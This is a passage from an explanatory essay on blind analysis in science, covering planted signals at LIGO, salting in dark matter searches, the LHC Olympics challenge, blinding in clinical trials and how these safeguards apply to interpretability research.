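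The test is therefore better evidence that the analysts could detect the signal than that they could describe it. They found the signal and judged it real without knowing the answer, but they already knew the right description when they corrected for the software errors. A single success is also weak evidence of how often the procedure works, even for signals this loud, because a procedure that missed four out of five would still have had a 20% chance of passing.

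LIGO and Virgo had run injection exercises before the Big Dog. Katsavounidis uses one of them, the Equinox event, to show how hard it can be to work out what produced a signal. One possible interpretation he gives is a merger of two non-spinning black holes, each with 70 times the sun's mass. The Big Dog was easier to interpret because the scientists on duty immediately recognised its rising pitch. The bigger difference is that, according to Kanner and Weinstein, the Big Dog was the first time the collaborations had agreed that the evidence was sufficient for a detection. Before 2011, it was unclear whether any amount of evidence would satisfy everyone.

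### Benefits and costs of the exercise

Kanner and Weinstein think that the possibility of a planted signal counteracted bias in two directions. People who hoped for a discovery had a reason to be careful, because the signal might be fake. People who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything still could not dismiss it, because they had to analyse it as if it were real.

Katsavounidis found the exercises valuable but says that they took a lot of people's time and delayed publications. He adds that the mere possibility of a planted signal may make analysts less attentive and less keen to search. He offers this as a personal view, without measurements. The Big Dog was too loud to ignore, so the enormous effort that went into it does little to contradict him. Weaker motivation would do more harm to the search for a faint signal, which takes patience.

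He suggests limiting injections to a short period announced in advance and revealing them quickly, even if the analysts have not perfected their answers. The injectors could also add the false signal in software after the detector has recorded its data. This would take fewer resources, but would test only the steps that follow recording.

The Big Dog also affected the first real detection. On 14 September 2015, LIGO recorded a loud signal during an engineering run, a period of testing with no injection team. Researchers who remembered 2010 still searched the injection channel, then dozens of others in case a disgruntled former employee had planted the signal. They already had a checklist and a review procedure from the 2010 drill, and they announced the discovery five months later. Kanner and Weinstein credit the drill with the calm they remember from that time. They are well placed to judge,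 although nobody can know how the collaboration would have done without it.

### False events in searches for dark matter

Dark matter searches use a routine form of secret signal injection called salting, which mixes false events into the real data. According to *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021), analysts may examine the whole signal region but do not know which events are false, how many there are or how they are distributed. Salting therefore suits detectors such as LUX, where hiding part of the data could let unexpected faults go unnoticed.

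A particle that hits the liquid xenon in LUX produces a flash of light and knocks electrons loose, which drift upwards and produce a second flash. To make salt, the team took flashes from calibration data that the analysts could not see and combined them into events resembling dark matter. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) reports that the team inserted roughly 100 such events across the detector and stored the list in a restricted database. One person guarded the database and, when the analysis was complete, revealed which surviving events were fake.

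Analysts must not be able to recognise salt (the planted events) from its place in the file. The CDMSlite team replaced real events with salt instead of adding extra ones, because their data format numbers events in sequence. They changed the recorded waveform but kept the time and other details. They wanted the salt that survived the cuts to look like a signal one to three times as large as the limit they expected to set. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that the team replaced 393 events and that 105 salt events remained in the signal region after the cuts. An analyst who noticed an excess could not know whether it was dark matter or salt.

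LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), the larger successor to LUX, uses far fewer planted events. LZ physicist Scott Haselschwardt says the team kept the number in its 2024 search below the upper limit from its first result. More would have looked suspicious, because the earlier data had already ruled out that many real events. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure of the LUX-ZEPLIN* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports no excess over the expected background after the team removed the planted events. In the newer 220 days of those data, seven of the eight planted events passed every cut, consistent with the efficiency the team had estimated by other means (Cottle, 2025).

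That agreement is reassuring, but eight events are too few for a precise check. Seven out of eight gives a 95% confidence interval for the true efficiency of about 47% to more than 99%. The team estimates efficiency from calibration data, which contain many more events. The main benefit of salt in LZ is that analysts who find a promising event can't be sure it is real.

A more recent LZ search shows that the salt has to match the signal. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025) looked for lighter dark matter particles, which produce fainter flashes. LZ's existing salt imitated heavy particles, and little of it fell in the range of this search. For the last 59% of the data, the team therefore added a second kind that imitated neutrinos from the sun, which look much like light dark matter. They calculated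 a 90% probability that between zero and three false events would survive the cuts. After finalising the analysis, they learned that the relevant part of the data contained one false event, which had passed the cuts. The search found 19 events, with no sign of dark matter but with evidence of solar neutrinos at 4.5 standard deviations.

Salt tests whether analysts throw away good events, but it is a weak test of whether they keep bad ones. The LUX team built its salt from real flashes, so it looked like clean data. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) reports that the team identified two groups of faulty events after removing the salt. In both groups, unrelated flashes had paired up by chance, and the first flash had an abnormal shape.

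Physicists also cannot use the list of planted events to identify what a surprising real event is. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that LZ has recorded one event that known background can hardly explain, and that the team does not claim a discovery. If an event like this is not on the list, physicists know no colleague planted it, but it could still be dark matter or an unfamiliar kind of background.

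### The LHC Olympics

To measure false discoveries, organisers need data that they know contain no signal. They can make such data in a mock-data challenge, where analysts work on artificial data whose contents only the organisers know. Kasieczka, Nachman and Shih ran one for particle physicists developing ways to find new particles without knowing in advance what to look for. More than 100 researchers took part, and *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes the results.

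The organisers gave the teams a labelled practice set of a million ordinary simulated collisions and 100,000 that contained a new particle. This particle had a mass of 3.5 TeV (a proton's is about 0.001 TeV) and decayed into two lighter particles of 0.5 and 0.1 TeV. The teams also received three unlabelled "black boxes", the first two with a million collisions each. For each box, they had to state how likely the data would be if there were no new particle, describe any particle they found and estimate how many collisions had produced it. The organisers also changed the simulation of ordinary collisions from box to box, because real data never match a simulation exactly.

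Box 1 contained 834 signal events with the same structure as the practice signal but different masses. The main particle had a mass of 3.823 TeV, and its products had masses of 0.732 and 0.378 TeV. Nine teams submitted blind results. Four found the main particle's mass, either within their own stated error or to within 0.2 TeV, but only one of them also described the rest of the signal accurately.

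A correct mass did not prove that a method worked. Zhongtian Dong, whose neural network was one of the four, writes that the network picked out too many events, with low confidence, and may not have captured any real signal.

Another team reported a particle of 3.5 TeV that decayed into particles of 0.5 and 0.1 TeV, exactly the masses in the practice set. The team had trained its classifier on the labelled examples and had time to examine only 200,000 of the million events. The team concluded that the method could recognise new physics but depended too much on the kind it had been trained on. Kasieczka and colleagues class this result as blind, although they also list its 3.5 TeV answer among those reported after the reveal.

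Box 2 was a blank, with no signal at all. Box 3 contained a particle of 4.2 TeV that decayed in two different ways, with 1,200 events of one kind and 2,000 of the other. The organisers had chosen these numbers so that a team that found only one kind would not see a significant excess. Kasieczka and colleagues describe five submissions for each of these boxes:

| Method | Box 2: no signal | Box 3: particle of 4.2 TeV |
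|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 4.8 TeV | A particle with partly invisible decay products |
| Recurrent neural network | 4.2 TeV | No signal |
| Clustering | 4.6 TeV | 3.1 TeV |
| QUAK, guided by example signals | 5 TeV | 5 to 5.5 TeV |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | No signal | 5.4 to 6.4 TeV |

Four of the five methods therefore reported a particle in the box that contained none. Kasieczka and colleagues suspect that the methods are vulnerable at high masses, where there are few collisions and chance fluctuations stand out. The four reported masses ranged from 4.2 to 5 TeV, and this disagreement might have warned the teams if they had compared answers first. The teams had practised on a data set that contained a signal, so they may naturally have expected one here too.

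The blank also changes how to read the results for Box 1. Principal component analysis, which flags events that do not fit the main patterns in the data, found the right mass there, but it reported a new particle in all three boxes, including the blank. If a method reports a particle whether or not one is present, its report is not evidence of a particle, even when the mass is right.

No method found the particle in Box 3. Its events lacked the structure that the practice signal shared with Box 1, which put methods tuned to that structure at a disadvantage. The one method that had correctly found nothing in Box 2 reported a particle at the wrong mass in Box 3. If the organisers had used only Box 1, the field would have looked much closer to having a working method than it was.

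### Designing a fair test

Organisers have to check that the planted signal is realistic and that they know what else is in the data. The people who planted LIGO's signal had made two mistakes in it. In Box 1 of the LHC Olympics, one of the altered settings unintentionally produced a bump among the ordinary collisions, and a team searching by hand reported it as an anomaly. The team had correctly noticed something unusual in the data, although it was not new physics. Someone who is not competing should therefore examine the data before the test begins. Researchers who plant hidden properties in language models need the same precaution.

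A single blank can reveal a serious problem, as Box 2 did, but it takes many to show that false discoveries are rare. Suppose a method wrongly finds a signal in 10% of empty data sets. It would have a 90% chance of passing a test with one blank, and about a 35% chance with ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a team would have to analyze 29 blanks without a false discovery. The analysts must not know how many blanks there are, or they could use their earlier answers to work out what the remaining cases should contain.

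The organisers also have to decide how to score the answers before seeing them. Kasieczka and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the methods directly because they had no single measure of success. In Box 1, they counted one answer as correct because the true mass lay within the team's stated error, and three others because they were within 0.2 TeV of the true mass. A team can meet the first standard more easily by stating a larger error. The second depends heavily on the margin chosen. If it had been 0.35 TeV, a team could have passed by repeating the mass from the practice set.

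Results that teams revise after the reveal need to be scored separately from their blind results. The team with the recurrent neural network used a threshold of 0.65 when testing it on the practice data. After the reveal, they raised the threshold to 0.75, added another cut and reported an excess just below 4 TeV in Box 1. The new settings may well be better, but the team would need to test them on a fresh box to show it.

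## What do clinical trials hide, from whom, and how much does it change results?

Medical researchers decide who receives the treatment in a trial, and they can hide that decision at two stages. Before a patient joins, allocation concealment keeps the doctor who enrols patients from knowing which group the next one will enter. After that, blinding keeps patients, carers, outcome assessors or data analysts from knowing who is receiving which treatment. Unlike LIGO's physicists, who planted a false signal in their data, medical researchers cannot plant a known effect in their patients.

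Allocation concealment is always possible, because someone other than the enrolling doctor can hold the list of assignments, but blinding is sometimes impossible. For example, a surgeon knows which operation she performed, and a patient knows whether he talked to a therapist.

### Hiding the next assignment

Suppose a trial tests a drug that does nothing. Half of its 200 patients are mildly ill and have an 80% chance of recovering, and the other half are severely ill and have a 40% chance. If researchers randomly choose half the patients to get the drug, the treated and untreated groups will each contain about 50 mildly ill and 50 severely ill patients, and about 60% of each group will recover.

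Now suppose the trial simply alternates between the drug and no treatment, so the doctor knows that the next patient will get the drug. A severely ill man arrives. The doctor hopes the drug will do well, or perhaps worries that the man is too frail for it, and asks him to come back next week. A mildly ill woman takes the place instead. If this happens often enough to put 60 mildly ill and 40 severely ill patients in the drug group, the control group has the opposite mixture:

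drug group: (60 × 0.8) + (40 × 0.4) = 64 of 100 recover

control group: (40 × 0.8) + (60 × 0.4) = 56 of 100 recover

The useless drug now seems to help eight patients in every hundred. Blinding everyone from then on would not remove the difference, because the groups were unequal before treatment began.

A random list of treatment assignments doesn't prevent bias if the doctor enrolling patients can read it. Schulz (1995) collected anonymous accounts of colleagues who had held assignment envelopes up to a light or searched an office for the code. Doctors can also work out an assignment without seeing the list. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. If a block of four contains two places for the drug and two for the control, a doctor who has seen the first two patients receive the drug knows the next two will get the control. Organisers can make this harder by varying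 the block size and keeping it secret, which matters most in trials where everyone can see who is being treated.

In 1948, a trial by Britain's Medical Research Council showed how to conceal treatment assignments. It tested streptomycin, then a new antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up a random order for each hospital, which none of the doctors knew, and put the assignments in sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient.

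After that, very little was secret on the wards. One group received bed rest and frequent injections, and the other received bed rest alone, with no dummy injections. The control patients did not know they were in a trial, a form of blinding that modern rules on consent would not allow. But the council did blind the two radiologists and the clinician who judged the X-rays. Each read the films separately, without knowing which patients had received streptomycin. They saw considerable improvement in 28 of the 55 treated patients and 4 of the 52 controls. Recording deaths took no such judgement, and within six months 4 treated patients and 14 controls had died.

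### How much concealment matters

Researchers usually measure the effect of poor concealment by comparing trials that concealed assignments well with trials that did not. They make these comparisons within meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials of the same treatment, so that the trials are as similar as possible. They express results as odds ratios. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. In the example above, the odds of not recovering were 36/64 with the drug and 44/56 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.72, although the true value is 1. Researchers would call this an exaggeration of 28%.

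In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz and three colleagues examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Compared with trials that reported adequate concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41%, and trials that did not report their method clearly exaggerated them by 30%. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17%.

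Later estimates of the bias from poor concealment are much lower. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, combined studies of this kind and found an average exaggeration of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 12%. Schulz and his colleagues had studied older trials from one field of medicine. In any such comparison, the trials with poor concealment may also have had other faults. The direct argument for concealment does not depend on the exact figure, since the example shows how the bias arises and hiding the list is an easy way to prevent it.

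The bias from poor concealment doesn't always favour the treatment. *The unpredictability paradox*, a review of trials with and without proper randomisation, found that control patients tended to have a worse outlook when researchers did not conceal the random allocation. Poor concealment usually made treatments look better than they were, but it could also hide a real effect or reverse its direction. A doctor who reserves a promising drug for the sickest patients, for example, will make it look worse. Researchers therefore cannot correct for poor concealment by subtracting a fixed amount from the result.

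Readers can judge this only if researchers report what they did. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan et al., 2025) sets out the current standard, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers must state who generated the random order, how they concealed it, and whether the people who enrolled patients or assigned them to groups had access to it. They must also state who was blinded after assignment, how they were blinded, and how similar the treatments were. Reports need to name who was blinded because researchers use "double-blind" in different ways, so the term does not tell readers whether the assessor or the analyst was blinded.

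The CONSORT checklist covers trial reporting rather than design. A trial that left its allocation list on the ward desk could satisfy the checklist by reporting that it had done so. A review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that reports in journals endorsing the checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the checklist caused the improvement.

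### Four people to blind

The bias that blinding prevents depends on who is blinded. Patients who know they received the new treatment may feel better because they expect to, and patients often report the outcome themselves. Patients who know they are in the control group may seek treatment elsewhere or leave the trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that when patients know their assignment, those in the control group drop out more often than those in the treatment group, which does not usually happen in well-designed trials with blinded patients.

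Carers who know the assignment may give one group more attention or discharge its patients sooner. Outcome assessors who know it may interpret an unclear X-ray or a halting walk more generously for one group. Analysts may choose how to handle missing data or odd cases after seeing which choice makes the treatment look better, as physicists might when choosing a cut.

A placebo can blind all four at once, but many treatments have no convincing placebo. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 258 trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Only 41% were double-blind. In the other 152, at least some of the patients or staff knew which treatment was being given.

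These open trials can often use blinded outcome assessment, as the streptomycin trial did. Someone from outside the ward can read the X-rays, examine photographs of wounds, or interview patients who have agreed not to mention their treatment. Of the 152 open trials, 125 had an outcome that someone needed to assess. Kahan and colleagues found that researchers seldom used blinded assessors and often didn't report whether they had.

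### The same patients, scored twice

Having a blinded and an unblinded assessor score the same patients is the most direct way to see whether knowing the treatment affects an assessor. A Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis did this at every examination. One group received intravenous cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with a steroid. A second received both drugs and weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third received placebo medicines and a sham exchange.

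The blinded neurologists found that neither treatment was better than placebo. But *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) reports that the unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from plasma exchange after 6, 12 and 24 months. Relying on their assessments would have led to recommending a demanding weekly procedure that did not work.

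Researchers often cite this trial, but it shows only that the bias can happen. The unblinded neurologists did not favour the other active treatment, and the apparent benefit of plasma exchange did not show up at every examination. To find out how typical the bias was, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for every trial in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Their paper, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), analyses 21 such trials with 4,391 patients.

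They divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors, so a result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. Suppose half of the control patients fail to recover and the blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.8. They would report that 44% of treated patients failed to recover. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would report 34%, so a benefit of 6 percentage points would become 16.

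In the trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and in a typical trial the difference between their results would have disappeared if the unblinded assessors had changed their verdict on about 3% of patients. The disagreements skewed the results because they tended to favor the treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, but 35% fewer among treated patients and only 18% fewer among controls. If they had been equally lenient with both groups, the comparison would have been much less distorted. High agreement between a blinded and an unblinded rater is therefore poor evidence that the unblinded rater is unbiased.

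Hróbjartsson and colleagues also guarded against their own expectations. They blanked out the relevant results in copies of the papers before judging how subjective each outcome was and how fair the comparison between assessors had been. For 16 of the trials, two of the researchers made these judgements at a separate location from the rest of the group.

The study is limited because the two assessments in every trial may have differed in more than blinding. One assessor might have been a nurse and the other a physician, or one might have examined the wound while the other saw a photograph. The results also varied greatly between trials, and the unblinded assessors were more optimistic in only 15 of the 21. The bias appeared larger for highly subjective outcomes, but the data were too sparse to establish this.

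Later work supports the main result. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports two similar comparisons alongside the 36%. On measurement scales, such as scores for pain or function, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. When the outcome was the time until an event, they exaggerated the ratio of event rates by 27%. A more recent search brought the pooled total to 43 trials with 7,055 patients, and the average exaggeration was 29% (confidence interval 8% to 45%).

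Unblinded assessors sometimes favour the control over the new treatment. They did so in some trials that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form. Assessors are biased towards whichever result they expect or want, so averaging over trials in which they were biased in opposite directions can make the bias look smaller than it is in any one trial.

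### Comparing blinded trials with open ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most research on blinding compares different trials. The most careful such study is MetaBLIND, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), with Hróbjartsson as a senior member of the team. The team selected 142 meta-analyses from 1,042 Cochrane reviews. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials, and together they covered 1,153 trials. The team compared the results of the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

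Earlier studies had mostly compared trials labelled "double-blind" with other trials. Moustgaard and colleagues separated the effects of blinding different people and accounted for who reported the outcome. A ratio below 1 again means lack of blinding made the treatment look better.

| Who was or wasn't blinded | Who determined the outcome | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
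| Patients | Patients themselves | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Carers | Carers, through decisions such as readmission | 173 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Carers | Blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | The assessors, using judgement | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Moustgaard and colleagues unexpectedly found no average difference in any of the five comparisons. They had sorted the assessors' outcomes by how much judgement each required, since bias should be greatest where judgement matters most. If anything, the estimates went the other way, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, but the uncertainty was large enough that this could be chance.

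The estimate for patients' own reports is particularly fragile. When Moustgaard and colleagues left out trials whose blinding was unclear, it rose from 0.91 to 1.10. Only a quarter of the 132 trials in that comparison had blinded their patients.

### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

The two studies disagree less about unblinded assessors than their averages suggest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's from 0.86 to 1.18, so an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would fit both. MetaBLIND is evidence against an average exaggeration of 36% across medicine, but it doesn't rule out a bias large enough to matter in a close decision.

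The trials also differ in ways that can hide a bias. Some are pragmatic: they admit a wide range of patients and do not closely control whether people take their medicine. Treatments tend to work less well under those conditions, and Moustgaard and colleagues point out that such trials may also be less likely to use blinding. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.80 in the unblinded, pragmatic trials and 0.68 in the blinded, tightly controlled ones. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit enough to lower the odds ratio by 15%, the unblinded trials will also show 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and a researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that blinding made no difference.

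Moustgaard and colleagues think that differences between trials more often bias the comparison in the opposite direction. In their data, the odds of adequate allocation concealment were three times as high in trials with blinded assessors. If poor concealment makes treatments look better, it should have made lack of blinding appear to do the same, even if it didn't. They adjusted for concealment, missing outcome data and trial size, one at a time, and the results hardly changed. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

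Misclassification is another likely cause. The MetaBLIND team counted a trial as blinded throughout if it used a placebo and called itself double-blind, unless the report said otherwise. Some patients and assessors in those trials will have worked out the treatment, and some trials that didn't mention blinding will have used a blinded assessor. Both errors make the two sets of trials more alike, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The team planned to repeat its analysis using only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few.

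The choice of meta-analyses may have had a similar effect. MetaBLIND could not measure the effect of blinding in fields where every trial is blinded because researchers consider it essential. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and open trials when their results look alike.

Comparisons within trials avoid most of these problems, because the patients and treatments are the same for both assessors. Their weakness is that few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and researchers who use both may do so because they expect bias. Of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, for which doctors may have stronger hopes than for a routine drug. Within-trial comparisons are therefore the better guide to whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's judgement, and they show clearly that it can, but they are a poor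 guide to the size of the bias in an average trial.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, keeping the 34 that compared different trials separate from the 7 that compared assessments or groups of patients within trials. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes, and estimated the exaggeration at 31%. For outcomes that patients report themselves, they estimated an exaggeration of 64% (a ratio of 0.36), with moderate certainty.

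That last figure is far from MetaBLIND's 0.91 and probably depends on a handful of trials. Hróbjartsson had earlier reviewed 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same study, and found that unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. The usual formula for converting standard deviations to odds ratios multiplies by π/√3, or about 1.81:

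e^(−0.56 × 1.81) ≈ 0.36

The close match suggests that the estimate comes mostly from those 12 trials. Moustgaard and colleagues describe the result as a finding about complementary and alternative medicine, where patients may have unusually strong expectations. It would be rash to apply it to a trial of blood-pressure tablets.

Comparisons between trials do sometimes find a difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) examined side effects instead of benefits, using 629 meta-analyses. In the 20 that could be used to study patient blinding, the odds ratio for harm was 32% lower in trials that did not blind patients. MetaBLIND had compared trials that were not double-blind with trials that were and found a similar ratio for harms, 0.64, although its interval included no difference. In both studies, drugs looked safer in open trials, as one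 would expect if doctors who favour a drug are slow to blame it for a patient's symptoms.

Moustgaard and colleagues recommend keeping blinding wherever feasible until others have repeated their study. Blinding assessors is reasonable, since an outside reader of X-rays costs little. An expensive or uncomfortable sham procedure is harder to justify on the same evidence.

### When the treatment reveals itself

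A trial can follow every rule of blinding and still fail to hide which treatment each patient received. In 2024 the US drug regulator considered the first application to approve MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Lykos Therapeutics had run two short-term trials in which patients received MDMA or a placebo alongside psychotherapy. Both trials gave positive results.

The company had designed both trials as double-blind, but MDMA has unmistakable effects within hours. The FDA told its outside advisers that these effects make blinding nearly impossible and that participants could accurately guess what they had received, a problem it called functional unblinding. Patients could then expect to improve if they knew they had taken MDMA, or be disappointed if they knew they hadn't.

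The trials used blinded central raters, who worked away from the clinic and did not know which treatment each patient had received. This protects against bias from a rater's hopes, but it cannot remove bias already present in what the rater sees or hears. Raters learn about the symptoms of post-traumatic stress largely from what patients tell them, so if a patient describes fewer nightmares because he expects to be better, a blinded rater will record an improvement.

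The advantage over placebo was 9 points on a symptom scale in one trial and 12 in the other. Public Citizen, a US consumer group that criticised the application, notes that the FDA and the company had agreed on 10 points as the low end of a meaningful improvement. It also quotes the FDA's statement, in a briefing document, that the likely bias from expectation "cannot be discounted while it also cannot be quantified". The FDA called the improvement clinically meaningful in its own presentation. But if expectation accounted for only 3 of the 12 points, that result would also fall below the agreed threshold.

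In June 2024 the advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, according to HCPLive's *Boadie Dunlop, MD, Reacts to the FDA Advisory Committee Meeting Vote* (2024). Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Committee Concerned About Bias Votes No on Psychedelic in PTSD* reports that those who voted no were concerned about functional unblinding. In addition, about a quarter of patients had dropped out before the long-term follow-up, and the FDA had questions about the treatment's effects on the heart and liver. That August the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial.

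One possible remedy is an active control, a comparison drug or a low dose that produces noticeable effects without the expected benefit. Public Citizen reports that the FDA had earlier proposed such controls. They can make the treatment harder to guess, but a control strong enough to feel like MDMA may have its own benefits or harms, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Guessing the treatment does not always distort the result. In the multiple sclerosis trial, Noseworthy and colleagues compared patients who guessed correctly with those who did not, in both the plasma exchange and placebo groups. They found no significant difference in how many improved or how soon the treatment failed. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* (2024) reports that side effects revealed the treatment in all four placebo-controlled antipsychotic trials that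 had tested their blinding. But it also describes two analyses of antidepressants, which found that side effects did not increase the drug's apparent advantage over placebo.

### Measuring whether the blinding worked

Researchers can test blinding by asking participants which treatment they think they received. The statistician Heejung Bang and her colleagues proposed a simple index for this in 2004, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

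blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants in the group

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if there are as many correct guesses as wrong ones.

Suppose each group has 100 patients. In the drug group, 60 guess the drug, 20 guess the placebo and 20 don't know, so the index is 0.40. In the placebo group, 25 guess the placebo, 55 guess the drug and 20 don't know, so the index is −0.30. Because 60% of the drug group and 55% of the placebo group guessed the drug, the guesses had little to do with what people received. Most patients hoped or assumed that they were getting the drug. The drug group's index alone would look like a failure of blinding, and neither the placebo group's index alone nor a combined figure of 0.05 would reveal that both groups mostly guessed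 the drug.

The serious dispute is about what a correct guess means. Suppose a drug with no side effects helps 70% of patients, compared with 30% on placebo. Nobody learns the assignments, and each patient guesses the drug if he feels better and the placebo if he doesn't. In each group, 70% guess right and 30% guess wrong, so both indices are 0.40, although the blinding was perfect until the drug began to work. For a useless drug tested in the same way, the two indices would average close to zero. If researchers treated a high index as a fault, they would mark down trials of the most effective treatments.

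Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking patients to guess their treatment before any benefit could appear. They can also ask patients the reason for their guess, which helps distinguish guesses based on side effects, such as a dry mouth, from those based on improvement, such as a lifted mood. Neither method helps much with MDMA, whose immediate effects reveal the treatment on the first day and may also be part of how it works.

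Few researchers test whether blinding worked. A review of 154 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials, cited in the antipsychotic study, found that blinding had been tested in only 16. CONSORT used to ask researchers to report any such test, but dropped the request in 2010, partly because of doubts about how to interpret the results. Its 2025 checklist instead covers how researchers achieved the blinding and how similar the treatments were. Readers can judge those facts without working out whether someone guessed the treatment from its side effects or its benefits.

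### Writing the conclusion before learning which group is which

Blinding can continue after the last patient has finished the trial. A data manager can replace the treatment names with the letters A and B, so that analysts can clean the data and run the planned tests without knowing whether a result favours the drug. This is medicine's nearest equivalent to a hidden offset in physics, although analysts can still see the size of the difference. The medical evidence is weakest for this form of blinding, since Wang and colleagues found its effect on results uncertain.

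Blinded interpretation extends blinding to the wording of the paper. Teppo Järvinen, a Finnish orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues described the procedure in 2014. A trial's researchers look at the main results for groups A and B and write two interpretations, one assuming that A received the treatment and one assuming that B did. They agree on both texts and sign them before learning which group was treated, and the paper uses the interpretation that applies. Järvinen's group had already done this in a trial that compared surgery on worn knee cartilage with sham surgery and found no significant difference.

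Suppose group A improves by 24 points and group B by 21, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 7. Authors who know which group had the operation may report a promising trend if it was A, but no significant difference if it was B. If they have to write both interpretations before learning which group had the operation, they can see that they are applying two standards to the same numbers, and they have to decide how large a difference matters without knowing which treatment it favours.

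The method gives less protection when the result is lopsided. If group A does far better, or reports a side effect that everyone associates with the drug, the authors will guess which group is which. The method also comes too late to change how anyone treated the patients or measured the outcomes. Järvinen's group found it practical and useful, but that is the judgement of the people who devised it, and it does not show how often the method would change an ordinary trial's conclusions.

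## Do held-out data and preregistration make blinding unnecessary?

Held-out data and preregistration also help interpretability researchers guard against their own hopes, and both are easier to arrange than blinding. Neither replaces blinding, because the three safeguards prevent different mistakes. Testing a claim on held-out data means using data that the researchers did not use to form the claim. Preregistering a test means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan, with a date, before running it.

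### What each safeguard stops

Held-out data stop a claim from fitting accidents of the first sample, as data prescaling does in physics. Suppose a researcher looks for a legal feature among 4,096 features that have nothing to do with law, and tests each on six legal and six non-legal passages. A feature that switches on and off at random has a 1 in 4,096 (2¹²) chance of classifying all twelve correctly, so she should expect to find about one perfect "legal feature" by luck. On twelve new passages, it will classify only about six correctly. But held-out data will not expose a flaw that the new passages share with the old ones.

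Preregistration stops a researcher from switching, without reporting it, to a metric or comparison that makes the feature look better. But the plan itself may be wrong, and according to *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, following it strictly can lock researchers into a faulty analysis. If she planned to set the legal feature to zero and then discovers that this damages the model on every kind of text, she has to depart from the plan. If she has already seen the results, she may prefer a fix that supports her hypothesis.

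Blinding prevents researchers from letting the result influence choices they haven't yet made. If a custodian had withheld the ablation scores for the legal passages, the researcher could have repaired her method without knowing which repair would give the result she wanted. But blinding doesn't make her report everything she tried. Suppose she analyses ten meaningless features blind, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and publishes whichever one succeeds. She has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one false positive. If she had registered all ten analyses beforehand, readers could see that she had left some out.

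If a program carries out a complete plan and nothing goes wrong, no choices remain open and blinding adds very little.

### New prompts from an old source

Researchers often hold out some of the prompts they wrote themselves, or fill the same template with new words. In the earlier example, the researcher's legal passages are formal and her other passages are chatty. If her feature really tracks formality, it might still classify 95% of her held-out passages correctly, but get most of a colleague's plain-English tenancy agreements and funeral sermons wrong. Her held-out test rules out luck, but separating law from formality requires passages like the colleague's, which are either legal or formal but not both.

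Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information similar cases provide:

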